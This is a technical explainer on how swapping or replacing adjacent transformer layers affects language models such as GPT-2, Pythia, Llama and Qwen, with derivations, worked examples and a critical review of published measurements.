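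LAMBADA is a stricter test because the model chooses from its entire vocabulary, so a ruined model scores close to zero. The test's designers chose passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. A good score after a middle swap therefore means the model can still use information from well before the end of the text.

These curves are plotted against relative depth, which runs from 0 to 1 in every model. Neighbouring points are about 0.09 apart in a 12-layer model and about 0.02 apart in a 48-layer model, so a collapse limited to the first pair looks gradual in the smaller model and abrupt in the larger one.

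## How does the curve differ between model families and sizes?

The clearest difference between families is that swapping the last two layers ruins Pythia's predictions but does little damage to GPT-2's. Lad and colleagues suggest several causes but acknowledge that they did not isolate any of them.

### Why the last pair matters more in Pythia than in GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers inside a network to zero at each training step, so the network learns not to depend heavily on any one of them. Lad and colleagues suggest that this made GPT-2 more redundant. That is plausible, but dropout removes scattered numbers rather than a whole layer's update, so it is unclear how much it helps a model tolerate a layer swap.

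They also point out that GPT-2 models have fewer parameters per layer and, at a similar total size, more layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers of about 31 million parameters each, while Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of about 50 million. They argue that deleting a GPT-2 layer removes less of the model because the layer has fewer parameters. This argument applies only indirectly to swapping layers, which removes nothing.

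The 355-million-parameter GPT-2 and Pythia-410M both have 24 layers, a residual stream of 1,024 numbers and about 12.6 million parameters per layer. Pythia is larger in total almost entirely because it has a separate unembedding matrix. Lad and colleagues describe the contrast at the last pair as a difference between the two families. If it holds for these two models, neither the number nor the size of the layers can explain it.

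The families also arrange their sublayers differently. In GPT-2, the MLP can use the output of the attention sublayer in its own layer, and a swap moves the two together. In Pythia, the sublayers run in parallel, so the MLP can only use attention output from earlier layers, and a swap may separate it from the attention sublayer it depended on most.

Results from another family, Meta's Llama 2, suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Llama 2 runs its sublayers one after the other, as GPT-2 does, but its last layers are still sensitive to order. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) swapped neighbouring layers throughout the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and tested it on LAMBADA. The model was fairly robust except at the first and last few layers. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled runs of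 consecutive layers in the same model, and perplexity rose sharply when they shuffled the last two. Shuffling two layers at random swaps them half the time, so the two tests are nearly the same.

Lad and colleagues looked for the source of the difference by comparing each sublayer's output before and after a swap in Pythia-1.4B and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. In the second half of Pythia, the attention outputs moved away from their usual direction. In GPT-2 they stayed close to it, as did the MLP outputs in both models. The late attention sublayers may therefore account for much of Pythia's sensitivity. But the two models differ in depth, dropout and sublayer arrangement, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

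Garcia measured how strongly each layer can magnify a small change in its input. For the last two layers, the largest magnification averaged 0.98 and 2.18 in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, compared with 10.6 and 12.3 in Pythia-410M. This fits the contrast between the two models, because a swap changes the input to both layers. But high magnification alone doesn't make a swap damaging. Layers 20 and 21 of Pythia-410M (counting from 0) have values of 4.5 and 9.8, yet even replacing one with the other does only 0.137 nats of damage, less than for any other neighbouring pair in that model. The measure describes the input change that a layer magnifies most, and a swap may cause a change that the layer barely responds to.

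The families also differ in how they encode position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the embedding once, while Pythia encodes position inside every attention sublayer by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Garcia trained two 16-layer models of 152 million parameters that differed only in this respect. Across all 54 pairs of layers up to four places apart, swaps raised the loss by an average of 3.42 nats in the model with GPT-2's method and 2.10 in the one with Pythia's. Rotation therefore doesn't seem to make swaps more damaging in general, although these averages don't show its effect on the last pair specifically.

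Dropout is still a reasonable explanation, but so are differences in training data. Training two models that differ only in whether they use dropout, then swapping the last two layers within each, would be a much better test than comparing existing families.

### Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5

For these three families, the evidence is Lad and colleagues' benchmark scores, which usually collapsed at the last layer as well as the first. This suggests that the exception is GPT-2, whose last pair is robust to swapping, rather than Pythia, whose last pair is sensitive to it.

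The evidence is only suggestive, because Lad and colleagues describe all the families together and do not separate swaps from deletions. Using a single matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding might also protect GPT-2 when its last two layers are swapped. Lad and colleagues suspect that this sharing explains an unusual rise in attention output in GPT-2's last layer. The Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models in their study also share the matrix, so if swapping the last pair ruins those models too, sharing can't be enough to protect GPT-2.

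### Swap distances in Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3

Garcia's *No Free Swap*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, covers 13 models from six families, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. The test prompts include code, dialogue and poetry. Most of the figures are for replacement, but Garcia lists true swap distances for three models:

| | Pythia-1.4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
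| Layers | 24 | 32 | 36 |
| Prompts | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Tokens per prompt | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit | 16-bit | 16-bit |
| Least damaging swap (counting from 0) | 19 and 20 | 25 and 26 | 25 and 26 |
| KL divergence of that swap, in nats | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.056 |

In all three models, the least damaging swap is well above the middle of the stack. In Llama, swaps do the least damage in layers 22 to 26. In Qwen, four of the five least damaging swaps are in layers 25 to 29, and the remaining one is between layers 20 and 21.

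In Pythia-1.4B, the least damaging swap is only three places before the last pair, where Lad and colleagues' curve shows that swaps are catastrophic in Pythia models. The damage must therefore rise very steeply over the last few layers, and "late layers are sensitive" would be a poor description of this model.

Qwen3-8B appears less tolerant of swaps than Llama-3.1-8B over most of its depth. Garcia reports 18 pairs in Qwen with damage below 0.10 nats, concentrated in layers 15 to 30. Garcia counts these among the 35 adjacent pairs in one passage, but among 102 pairs up to three places apart in another. If all 18 lie within layers 15 to 30, they can't all be adjacent, because that range has only 15 adjacent pairs. In that case, at least 20 of Qwen's 35 adjacent swaps cause damage of 0.10 nats or more.

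In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, each of the 31 swaps raises the loss by less than 0.10 nats, which increases perplexity by at most about 10.5%. Garcia reports 31 swaps below 0.05 nats in the table but 26 in its note. The lower count also conflicts with the replacement results, which put at least 27 swaps below 0.05 nats. All of these figures are compatible with the 0.10 limit.

Those 31 pairs include the first and the last, so if the result is right, Llama-3.1-8B has no catastrophic edge. That would be a larger difference between families than the one between GPT-2 and Pythia. The result is hard to reconcile with the sensitive edges that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B, or with the collapse in benchmark scores that Lad and colleagues report after first-layer interventions. The damage at the first pair may well vary between families. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, replacement between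 the first two layers did about 25 times less damage than in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2. It would still be wise to repeat the first swap in Llama-3.1-8B on longer texts before relying on this result.

### How far the distances can be compared

Garcia warns against ranking models by these numbers, and the Qwen3-8B results show why. An earlier run with 200 prompts of 64 tokens gave 0.018 nats for the least damaging swap. A later run with 500 prompts of 128 tokens gave a minimum of 0.056 nats, about three times as high. Qwen's least damaging swap does less damage than Pythia-1.4B's by the earlier figure, but more than twice as much by the later one. The ranking of layer pairs within Qwen changed little between runs.

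Garcia reports a statistical uncertainty of about ±5.5% for the later figure. This covers chance variation from drawing similar prompts, but not the effect of using a different kind or length of prompt, which is evidently much larger.

Arithmetic precision matters most for very small distances. Garcia ran Llama and Qwen in bfloat16, which spaces neighbouring numbers 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. If the program stores logits of that size in bfloat16, their rounding errors have a variance of 0.125²/12, or about 0.0013. For small differences, KL divergence is about half the variance of the difference between the original and swapped models' logits, so independent rounding in both could produce about 0.001 nats without any real damage. Whether this affected Garcia's result depends on how the program stored the logits, but Llama's 0.001 may be close to the smallest distance the test could detect.

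The vocabularies also differ in size, with about 50,000 tokens in Pythia, 128,000 in Llama 3.1 and 152,000 in Qwen3. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, so one position in Qwen may cover more text than one in Pythia. If a swap raises the loss by 0.012 nats per word in two models, the increase per token is 0.010 nats in a model that uses 1.2 tokens per word and 0.008 in one that uses 1.5, so a per-token difference of this size between models would mean very little.

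The gap between Llama and Qwen is probably too large to dismiss in this way, since even Qwen's earlier figure, from prompts as short as Llama's, is 18 times Llama's. We can reasonably conclude that the best swap damages Llama-3.1-8B less than Qwen3-8B, but not that the difference is 56-fold. Pythia and Qwen are too close to rank.

### Are deeper models more robust?

In the 2025 abstract, Lad and colleagues dropped their claim that deeper models are more robust. Even if the pattern is real, it may arise simply because a single layer usually does a smaller share of the computation in a deeper model.

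If a 48-layer model did the same computation as a 24-layer model in steps half as large, each layer would add half as much to the residual stream, and its update would be half as sensitive to changes in the stream. The error from a swap depends on how much each layer's update changes the other's, so it would fall to a quarter. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance, so the damage measured that way would fall to a sixteenth. The error from deleting a layer would fall only to a half, and the resulting KL divergence to a quarter.

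Real models don't divide their work this neatly, but the example shows that deeper models could look far more robust just because each swap disturbs a smaller share of the computation. An experimenter could make the shares more similar by exchanging two neighbouring blocks of two layers each in the 48-layer model, and compare the damage with that from a single adjacent swap in the 24-layer model.

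Depth is also hard to separate from size. As GPT-2 grows from 12 layers to 48, its residual stream widens from 768 numbers to 1,600 and its parameter count rises about twelvefold. Some of the other models Lad and colleagues studied would make better comparisons. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B are equally deep, as are Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, so differences within these pairs can't come from depth. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same architecture and size but different training data, so comparing them would help show how much the data matters.

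Garcia also reports a trend with depth, but it is based on replacement distances. The three models with published swap distances show no simple trend. Qwen3-8B has the most layers, yet its least damaging swap does more damage than Llama's under either set of prompts. A deeper model therefore isn't always more tolerant of swaps than a shallower one, though three models from three families can't rule out an effect of depth.

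The sensitive edges may also grow with the model. Sun and colleagues compared the residual stream at different depths and found a distinct group of layers at the start, with two layers in Llama 2 7B and three in the 40-layer Llama 2 13B. They identified these groups by the similarity between vectors, not by swapping layers. If the swap-sensitive region grows in the same way, adding layers would not greatly reduce the share of damaging swaps, whereas that share would shrink steadily if only the first pair were sensitive.

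### Larger models and other architectures

As of December 2026, no adjacent-swap results appear to have been published for language models much larger than 8 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues studied the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but they compared the sizes by skipping layers rather than swapping them. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses "layer swapping" to mean exchanging layers between the original OLMo2-13B and a fine-tuned copy. Each layer keeps its place in the order, so the test doesn't measure how well the model tolerates reordering.

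There also appear to be no results for mixture-of-experts models. These replace the single MLP in some or all layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A swap could do more damage than in an ordinary model, because a small change in the router's input may change which experts it selects. It could also do less damage if the experts' functions overlap enough.

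The nearest evidence comes from training new models. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) compared its chosen layer order with 21 random orders of the same components, using a few rules to exclude obviously bad ones. Each model had 2 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. The chosen order's final loss was about 1.8 standard deviations below the average for the random orders, so order seems to affect how well such a model learns. But each model trained with its own order from the start, so the result doesn't show how much swapping layers would harm a model that is already trained.

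Evidence is also lacking for models that alternate between attention types. Some combine full attention, which can look back over the whole text, with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. Others combine it with sliding-window attention, which covers only recent tokens. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) reports abrupt changes at the full-attention layers of models with recurrent layers, especially at the first such layer. The researchers found no such changes in Tiny Aya Global and OLMo-3, which use sliding windows. Swaps in sliding-window models may therefore have effects more like those in ordinary transformers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

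In a model that repeats three recurrent layers and one full-attention layer, about half of the neighbouring pairs contain both types. If swapping layers of different types does more damage than swapping layers of the same type, the damage curve would rise and fall every four layers instead of staying low through the middle. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect order to matter in such models. It presents a theorem showing that simplified hybrids with different layer orders can differ in what they can compute. A trained model might still tolerate many individual swaps.

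## Why can neighbouring layers change places with so little damage?

The damage from an adjacent swap stays low if the two layers' updates are small, if neither layer depends much on the other, or if later layers shrink the resulting error. Any one of these conditions can be enough, and different conditions may matter at different depths.

### The swap error

Let *x* be the stream that enters the pair, *f* the update of the layer that normally runs first, and *g* the update of the layer that normally runs second. Because attention draws on earlier tokens, *x* stands here for the vectors of all the tokens together. As in the comparison with deletion, subtracting the swapped result from the normal one gives the swap error:

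[g(x + f(x)) − g(x)] − [f(x + g(x)) − f(x)].

The first bracket is the change in *g*'s output when *f* runs first, and the second is the change in *f*'s output when *g* runs first.

For small updates, a derivative approximates each bracket. The derivative g′(x), also called the Jacobian, is a matrix that converts a small change in the stream into the resulting change in *g*. The swap error is then approximately

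g′(x)f(x) − f′(x)g(x).

The omitted terms shrink faster than these two as the updates get smaller. Garcia derives the same expression. The formula depends on the skip connection, which Zhao and colleagues credit with making neighbouring layers commutative.

The error can be small because both terms are small or because they cancel. The terms always cancel when the two layers are identical, since swapping identical layers changes nothing. Garcia points out that they nearly cancel when the layers are similar, and may also do so when the layers are dissimilar. A swap that does little damage therefore doesn't show that the layers operate independently.

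### A worked example

Suppose the stream has only two numbers and starts at (1, 1). The first layer adds *a* times the second number to the first number, and the second layer adds *a* times the first number to the second number. In matrix form, f(x) = Ax and g(x) = Bx, where

A = [[0, a], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [a, 0]].

With a = 0.1, the normal order turns (1, 1) into (1.1, 1) and then into (1.1, 1.11). The swapped order gives (1, 1.1) and then (1.11, 1.1). The two results differ by 0.01 in each coordinate, so the error has length √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. For any a, the difference is (BA − AB)x = (−a², a²), which has length √2·a².

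Deleting the second layer leaves (1.1, 1), which is off by 0.11. Deleting the first layer, as Lad and colleagues did in their matched deletions, leaves (1, 1.1), which is off by about 0.10.

| Value of *a* | Error from the swap | Error from deleting the second layer | Error from deleting the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.127 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |

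Tripling *a* from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the swap error nine times as large, but the deletion errors only three to four times as large. The swap error grows with the square of *a* because each of its terms is the product of one layer's update and the other layer's sensitivity, both of which are proportional to *a*. At *a* = 1, the swap is as harmful as deleting the first layer, and above 1 it is more harmful.

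The swap error depends on whether either layer uses what the other changes, as well as on the size of the changes. Suppose instead that the first layer adds *a* times the first number to that number, and the second layer does the same with the second number. Neither layer uses anything the other changes, so the swap error is exactly zero even if *a* is 10, although deleting either layer would do severe damage.

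### Small updates

In a transformer, the size that matters is the update's length compared with the stream's. The normalisation step ahead of each sublayer removes the stream's length, so the sublayer responds only to its direction. Adding *f* to the stream turns it by an angle of roughly |f|/|x|, where the bars denote length. If *c* stands for how sharply the layers respond to such a turn, the swap error as a share of the stream's length is at most about

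c × (|f|/|x|) × (|g|/|x|).

The stream usually gets longer as updates accumulate, so an update of a given length changes it less at greater depth.

In deep models, the average layer's update is much shorter than the stream it is added to. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the average update is 0.54 times as long as the stream in a model with 12 layers, 0.29 to 0.37 times in models with 32 to 40 layers, and 0.18 times in a model with 64. The squares of these ratios are about 0.29, 0.08 to 0.14, and 0.03. If layers interacted equally strongly in every model, a typical swap error in the 64-layer model would be about one-ninth as large as in the 12-layer model.

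These averages don't show how the ratio varies within a model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured each layer's update in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ten school-level maths problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop fits the low damage from swaps in the upper half of the models Garcia tested, and the later rise gives one reason why the damage increases again at the end. This pattern doesn't explain why swaps also do little damage in much of the first half, where the ratio is higher.

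Near the input, the stream contains little besides the token's embedding, so the first updates can change its direction a great deal. Garcia's measurements suggest that the first layer is much more sensitive than the second. In the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, the largest magnification of a small change in the input averages 17.7 at the first layer and 1.8 at the second. In Pythia-410M, the averages are 15.0 and 1.7.

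Swapping the first two layers adds the second layer's update to the first layer's input. To a first approximation, this could change the first layer's own update by up to 15 or 18 times the length of what was added. The second layer also loses the first layer's update, which normally makes up much of its input. The derivative can't reliably predict the exact error when changes are this large, but there is no reason to expect the error to be small. These two changes are a good explanation for the collapse that Lad and colleagues found at the first pair.

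Llama-3.1-8B fits the explanation less well. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) compared the derivative of each layer's update alone with that of the whole layer, which includes the skip connection. The ratio of their sizes falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth in this model, so near the input a layer's response to a disturbance comes almost entirely from its update. An early swap should therefore do a lot of damage, yet in Garcia's results the damage from the first swap is below 0.10 nats. This is another reason to repeat Garcia's measurement.

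### Weak interaction

Csordás and colleagues also ran a test that measures one of the two brackets in the swap error. They skipped a layer and recorded how much the update of each later layer changed, as a share of its usual length. For the layer directly after the skipped one, this is

|g(x + f(x)) − g(x)| / |g(x + f(x))|.

In the first half of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, skipping a layer often changed later updates considerably, so those layers seem to build on one another. The effect was much weaker in the second half, even though the layers there were still about as important for the next-token prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the layers in the second half make important but mostly independent contributions.

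The evidence is fairly strong for the problems they tested, because they recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts instead of an average. However, the test doesn't measure the other bracketed term, the change in *f* after *g* has run. In the normal order, the earlier layer never receives the later layer's update, so measuring its response requires a swap or a similar intervention.

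Fernando and Guitchounts studied how neighbouring layers interact by comparing each layer's main output directions with the next layer's main input directions. A layer's main input directions are the 64 it magnifies most, and its main output directions are the 64 in which the magnified changes come out. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, two random sets of 64 directions would overlap by 64/4,096, or about 1.6%. The measured overlap was at or near chance in this model and in the other two they studied.

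If the next layer responds only weakly to what the previous one adds, g′(x)f(x) will be small. But the comparison covers how changes pass through a layer, and the update f(x) may lie in other directions. Fernando and Guitchounts also fed each token's vector through the layer alone, which leaves out attention to earlier tokens. The overlap was just as low in an untrained model, so training didn't create this separation.

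*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) seems to report the opposite. In more than 30 language models, the leading directions of different layers were aligned, and in the Pythia models examined during training, the alignment between neighbours grew stronger. But the paper compared the layers' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other.

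Both results can be true, because two neighbouring layers may respond to the same features of the stream and produce similar updates while responding little to each other's output. The order of such layers would matter little. Alignment alone does not guarantee this, because layers with the same leading directions can still give different results when swapped.

The most direct test would apply two layers to the same stream in both orders and measure the distance between the results before any later layer runs. In *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, Chang and Chang (2025) propose this kind of measurement, called an activation commutator, but present only a plan for evaluating it. Current evidence about the size of the swap error in language models is therefore indirect.

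### What later layers do to the error

Suppose the swapped pair leaves a small error *e* in the stream. If the next layer's update is *h*, the error after that layer is approximately

e + h′(x)e.

In each layer after the swap, the skip connection passes the error caused by the swap on unchanged, and the layer adds its own response to that error. The error shrinks if the response points against it and grows if the response points the same way.

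Garcia's figures show that models differ in how much growth they allow. The average largest magnification falls to 0.75 at layer 20 (counting from 0) in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, but only to 1.05, at layer 12, in Pythia-410M, before the steep rise towards that model's last layers.

Garcia argues that disturbances decay when a layer's magnification is below 1. That doesn't follow, because magnification describes the layer's update without the skip connection. A layer with a magnification of 0.75 can multiply an error by anything from 0.25 to 1.75, depending on the error's direction. A low magnification therefore limits how fast an error can grow but doesn't guarantee that it shrinks. Pythia's later layers have high magnifications, which allow an error to grow much faster, though only in some directions.

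Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the derivatives of all 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B to find how a small change at the bottom affects the stream at the top. They summarised the result with the effective rank, which is about *k* if the response is spread evenly over *k* directions and is close to zero in all the others. The effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for the whole stack. A small error near the input can therefore change the final stream mainly along about seven of its 4,096 directions.

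Training produces much of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the effective rank of the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards.

This could explain why models tolerate many disturbances, since an error in a random direction would mostly miss the few directions that matter. It could also explain why some disturbances are so harmful, since an error along one of the leading directions may still grow a great deal. Effective rank measures how widely the response is spread, not how strong it is. A swap error is not random, because it comes from layers whose updates the rest of the model uses.

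Later layers may also compensate more specifically, an effect called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises the main findings. McGrath and colleagues saw layers compensate for one another in Chinchilla 7B and called this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs in that model normally reduce the score of the leading token. If a deletion has already lowered that score, they can restore part of it by reducing it less. Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a few neurons that counteract this kind of erasure.

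Most of these experiments involved deletions, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to swaps. Normalisation can help after a deletion because losing an update may shorten the stream, and the final rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. A swap keeps both updates and probably changes the length much less, so this effect should be weaker. The late MLPs could respond to a swap as they do to a deletion, provided the swap lowers the leading token's score. Comparing the normal and swapped streams at every later layer would show whether the error shrinks.

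### What the moved layers add to the stream

Lad and colleagues tested more directly what happens to the two layers in a swap by comparing sublayer outputs in Pythia-1.4B and the largest GPT-2. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point opposite ways.

For the layer that moves earlier in the order, the three comparisons are:

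- **Self-similarity** compares the layer's output after the swap with its own output in the normal order, g(x) with g(x + f(x)).
- **Index similarity** compares its output after the swap with the output of the layer whose place it took, g(x) with f(x).
- **Adjacent similarity** compares the two neighbours in the unaltered model, f(x) with g(x + f(x)).

The formulas describe whole layers, but Lad and colleagues calculated the similarities separately for each type of sublayer. The results changed noticeably about halfway through both models:

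| Sublayers | Self-similarity | Index similarity | Adjacent similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs before the midpoint, both models | High, but below index similarity | Highest of the three | Below index similarity |
| MLPs after the midpoint, both models | High | Towards 0 | Towards 0 |
| Attention after the midpoint, Pythia | Falls | Towards 0 | Towards 0 |
| Attention after the midpoint, GPT-2 | High | High | High |

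The first row covers the layers between the earliest ones and the midpoint. Lad and colleagues also write that index similarity drops sharply around the midpoint in all their plots, which is hard to reconcile with the high values they describe for GPT-2's later attention sublayers. Whether the midpoint marks a boundary between stages of processing is a separate question.

High self-similarity means that a moved layer adds much the same update as before, as a small swap error requires. But cosine similarity can be high even when the updates differ substantially. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.95 still differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 32% of their length. Cosine similarity also ignores changes in length, so a layer could add half its usual update and still score 1. The similarities therefore support the account of the swap error but don't show how large the error is.

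### Refinement or independence?

Lad and colleagues interpret the high index similarity before the midpoint as evidence of iterative refinement, which Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks. Alternatively, the layers may do unrelated work, so neither update depends on whether the other is present.

Two layers can be swapped without changing the result even when both refine the same estimate. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 0 and should reach 8. One layer covers half of the remaining distance, and the next covers a quarter of it. In the normal order they add 4 and then 1, and in the swapped order they add 2 and then 3, so the total is 5 either way. Each layer's update depends heavily on whether the other has already run, but the swap error is exactly zero because running second reduces each update by the same amount, 1.

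The similarity scores can help distinguish the explanations. If the layers are independent, g(x) equals g(x + f(x)), so self-similarity should be 1 and index similarity should equal adjacent similarity. Neither holds for the MLPs before the midpoint. A layer that moves earlier produces an update more like that of the layer it replaced than like its own usual one. Once the earlier layer has run, the later layer's update is less similar to the earlier layer's. We would expect this if layers don't repeat work already done, so it is good evidence for some form of refinement.

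After the midpoint, the MLPs look much more independent. They keep producing their usual updates after a swap, and these have little in common with their neighbours' updates. Lad and colleagues describe these layers as specialised, and layers in the second half of the 70-billion-parameter Llama were also mostly independent in the skipping experiments. GPT-2's later attention sublayers, by contrast, produce similar updates whichever of them runs first. Neither explanation seems to cover the whole model.

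In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven model families on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring updates partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two updates are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Updates from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

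Two independent layers could still show a negative similarity if they always added opposing vectors. To check this, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's update and found that the next layer's correction grew or shrank roughly in proportion, so the second layer evidently responds to the first. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and appeared as training went on, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

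Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit. How much damage a swap then does depends on whether each layer can correct the other. In the example above, suppose the first layer overshoots by adding 1.25 times the remaining distance instead of half of it. The layers then add 10 and −0.5 in the normal order, and 2 and 7.5 in the swapped order. Both orders add 9.5 in total, even though the second update partly reverses the first in the normal order.

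Suppose the second layer can remove only what the first layer has added. If the first adds 10 and the second removes a fifth of it, the normal order gives 8. After a swap, the second layer runs first, when there is nothing to remove, so the result is 10. The order can therefore matter when one layer corrects what the other adds.

Patrawala and colleagues did not swap layers, so their results don't show which kind of correction is more common. The opposition is strongest in the first two-thirds of each model's layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, swaps do the least damage just beyond that region, in layers 22 to 26 of 32. This would fit one-way corrections, but smaller updates could produce the same pattern.

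The opposition was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout may be the reason. Lad and colleagues likewise suspected that dropout may explain why GPT-2 tolerates swapping its last two layers. Since GPT-2 was one of only two models in the similarity tests, those results may not apply to newer families such as Llama. Patrawala and colleagues did not study Pythia.

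Refinement doesn't guarantee that a model will tolerate swaps either. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six transformers that make predictions from tables of data. The stream changed little between neighbouring layers, and the representations became more useful with depth. They also trained a model that runs a single layer repeatedly, which performed about as well as a six-layer model while using a fifth as many parameters. These results suggest that the layers do overlapping work.

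Even so, these models were more sensitive to layer swaps than language models are. One possible reason is that they are smaller, so each layer may make a larger change. Another is that layers can refine the same result in a particular order, for example by making coarse changes first and fine ones later.

### Recovering a lost order

Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, shows that the original order of the layers leaves clear traces in at least one residual network, so low damage from swaps need not mean that the order is arbitrary. The network came from a puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street, which took a trained network apart, shuffled the pieces and asked people to reassemble it. The network has 48 residual blocks, each made of two linear layers with a simple nonlinear step between them, and predicts a single number from 48 inputs. Jane Street also supplied 10,000 rows of data with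 the original network's predictions.

Park first worked out which linear layers belonged together, then searched for the order of the 48 blocks. The search started from a rough guess and tried swapping each of the 47 neighbouring pairs, keeping a swap only if it brought the network's predictions closer to the original ones. It repeated these sweeps until no swap helped.

Park tried three starting orders, and the search recovered the exact original order from each. The error in this table is the mean squared difference from the original predictions:

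| Starting order | Initial error | Sweeps that changed the order | Swaps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the length of each block's update on the raw input | 0.0368 | 13 | 122 |
| By the size of each block's output weights | 0.0759 | 6 | 72 |
| By a ranking based on trial swaps | 0.0030 | 5 | 37 |

For the third starting order, Park tested all 1,128 swaps of two blocks, including blocks far apart, and used the results to estimate which block in each pair should come first. The estimates were almost entirely consistent. Only 22 of the 17,296 possible sets of three blocks formed a cycle in which A should precede B, B should precede C, and C should precede A. In all three runs, the final search used only adjacent swaps, and the other two runs reached the answer without these estimates.

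Park notes that the difference between two orders of the same pair is roughly proportional to the product of the two update lengths, as in the derivation above. Small differences were still enough to guide the search. The last swap reduced the error to zero from 0.000052 in two of the runs and from 0.000223 in the third. If the normalised outputs have a standard deviation of 1, a single misplaced pair typically shifted the predictions by 0.7% of a standard deviation in the first two runs and 1.5% in the third.

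The runs also suggest that some pairs matter much more than others. Each adjacent swap changes the relative order of only one pair, so the starting order based on output weights had at most 72 pairs the wrong way round. Its initial error was still about twice that of the order based on update lengths, which took 122 swaps to correct.

This network has no attention and is far simpler than a language model. Park could also compare every order with exact predictions from the original, whereas in a large model running in 16-bit arithmetic, rounding might hide the effect of the least damaging swaps. Matching the original predictions also doesn't show that the trained order is the most accurate. The same data include the true values, so scoring the swapped networks against them would test whether any other order predicts better.

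## Does a cheap swap mean that two layers are equivalent or can be removed?

No, a swap tests only whether two layers can run in reverse order. Replacement tests whether one layer can work in place of the other, and deletion tests how much the model's performance drops without a layer. A pair of layers can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

### Order, substitution and contribution

In the earlier example, two layers each change a different number in the stream. If the stream starts at (1, 1) and each layer doubles its own number, either order gives (2, 2), so swapping them changes nothing. Deleting the second layer gives (2, 1), which is off by 1. Replacing the second layer with a copy of the first doubles the first number twice and leaves the second unchanged. This gives (4, 1), a larger error of √5, or about 2.24.

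Two more made-up pairs give other combinations. In both, the stream is a single number that starts at 0 and normally reaches 8.

| Pair of layers | Error from a swap | Error from a replacement | Error from a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: each doubles a different number | 0 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Identical: each adds 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Backup: the earlier layer adds 8, the later one adds whatever is still missing | 8 | 8 or 0 | 0 |

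In the backup pair, the later layer normally adds nothing, and if the earlier layer is missing, the later one adds the full 8. The model can therefore do without either one alone. But after a swap, the backup layer runs first and adds 8, and the other layer then adds another 8, for a total of 16. The replacement error depends on which layer is copied, since two copies of the earlier layer add a total of 16, while two copies of the backup layer add only 8.

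The middle layers of Llama 2 7B seem closer to the separate pair than to the identical one. When Sun and colleagues replaced a run of middle layers with copies of the centre layer, benchmark scores quickly fell to chance. Skipping the same layers did less harm, and running them in a random order did even less. They concluded that the middle layers have "some degree of uniformity (but not redundancy)". They also found that repeating the centre layer made the stream drift away from its usual values, which may be why copying did more harm than skipping.

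### Swapping compared with replacing

To measure replacement, Garcia overwrites each layer of a pair with the other in turn, averages the KL divergence over the prompts, and takes the larger of the two results. In Qwen3-8B, swapping layers 25 and 26 did 0.056 nats of damage, equivalent to a rise in perplexity of about 6%, while replacement did 0.334 nats, equivalent to a rise of about 40%. Replacement did at least 0.171 nats of damage in all 102 pairs tested.

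Garcia calls taking the larger result conservative, but it makes the gap between replacement and swapping look bigger. This effect is probably too small to explain the gap for layers 25 and 26. In about 90% of the neighbouring pairs with usable results, the larger figure was at most 2.68 times the smaller. Even at that ratio, the smaller figure for layers 25 and 26 would be 0.125 nats, more than twice the damage from the swap.

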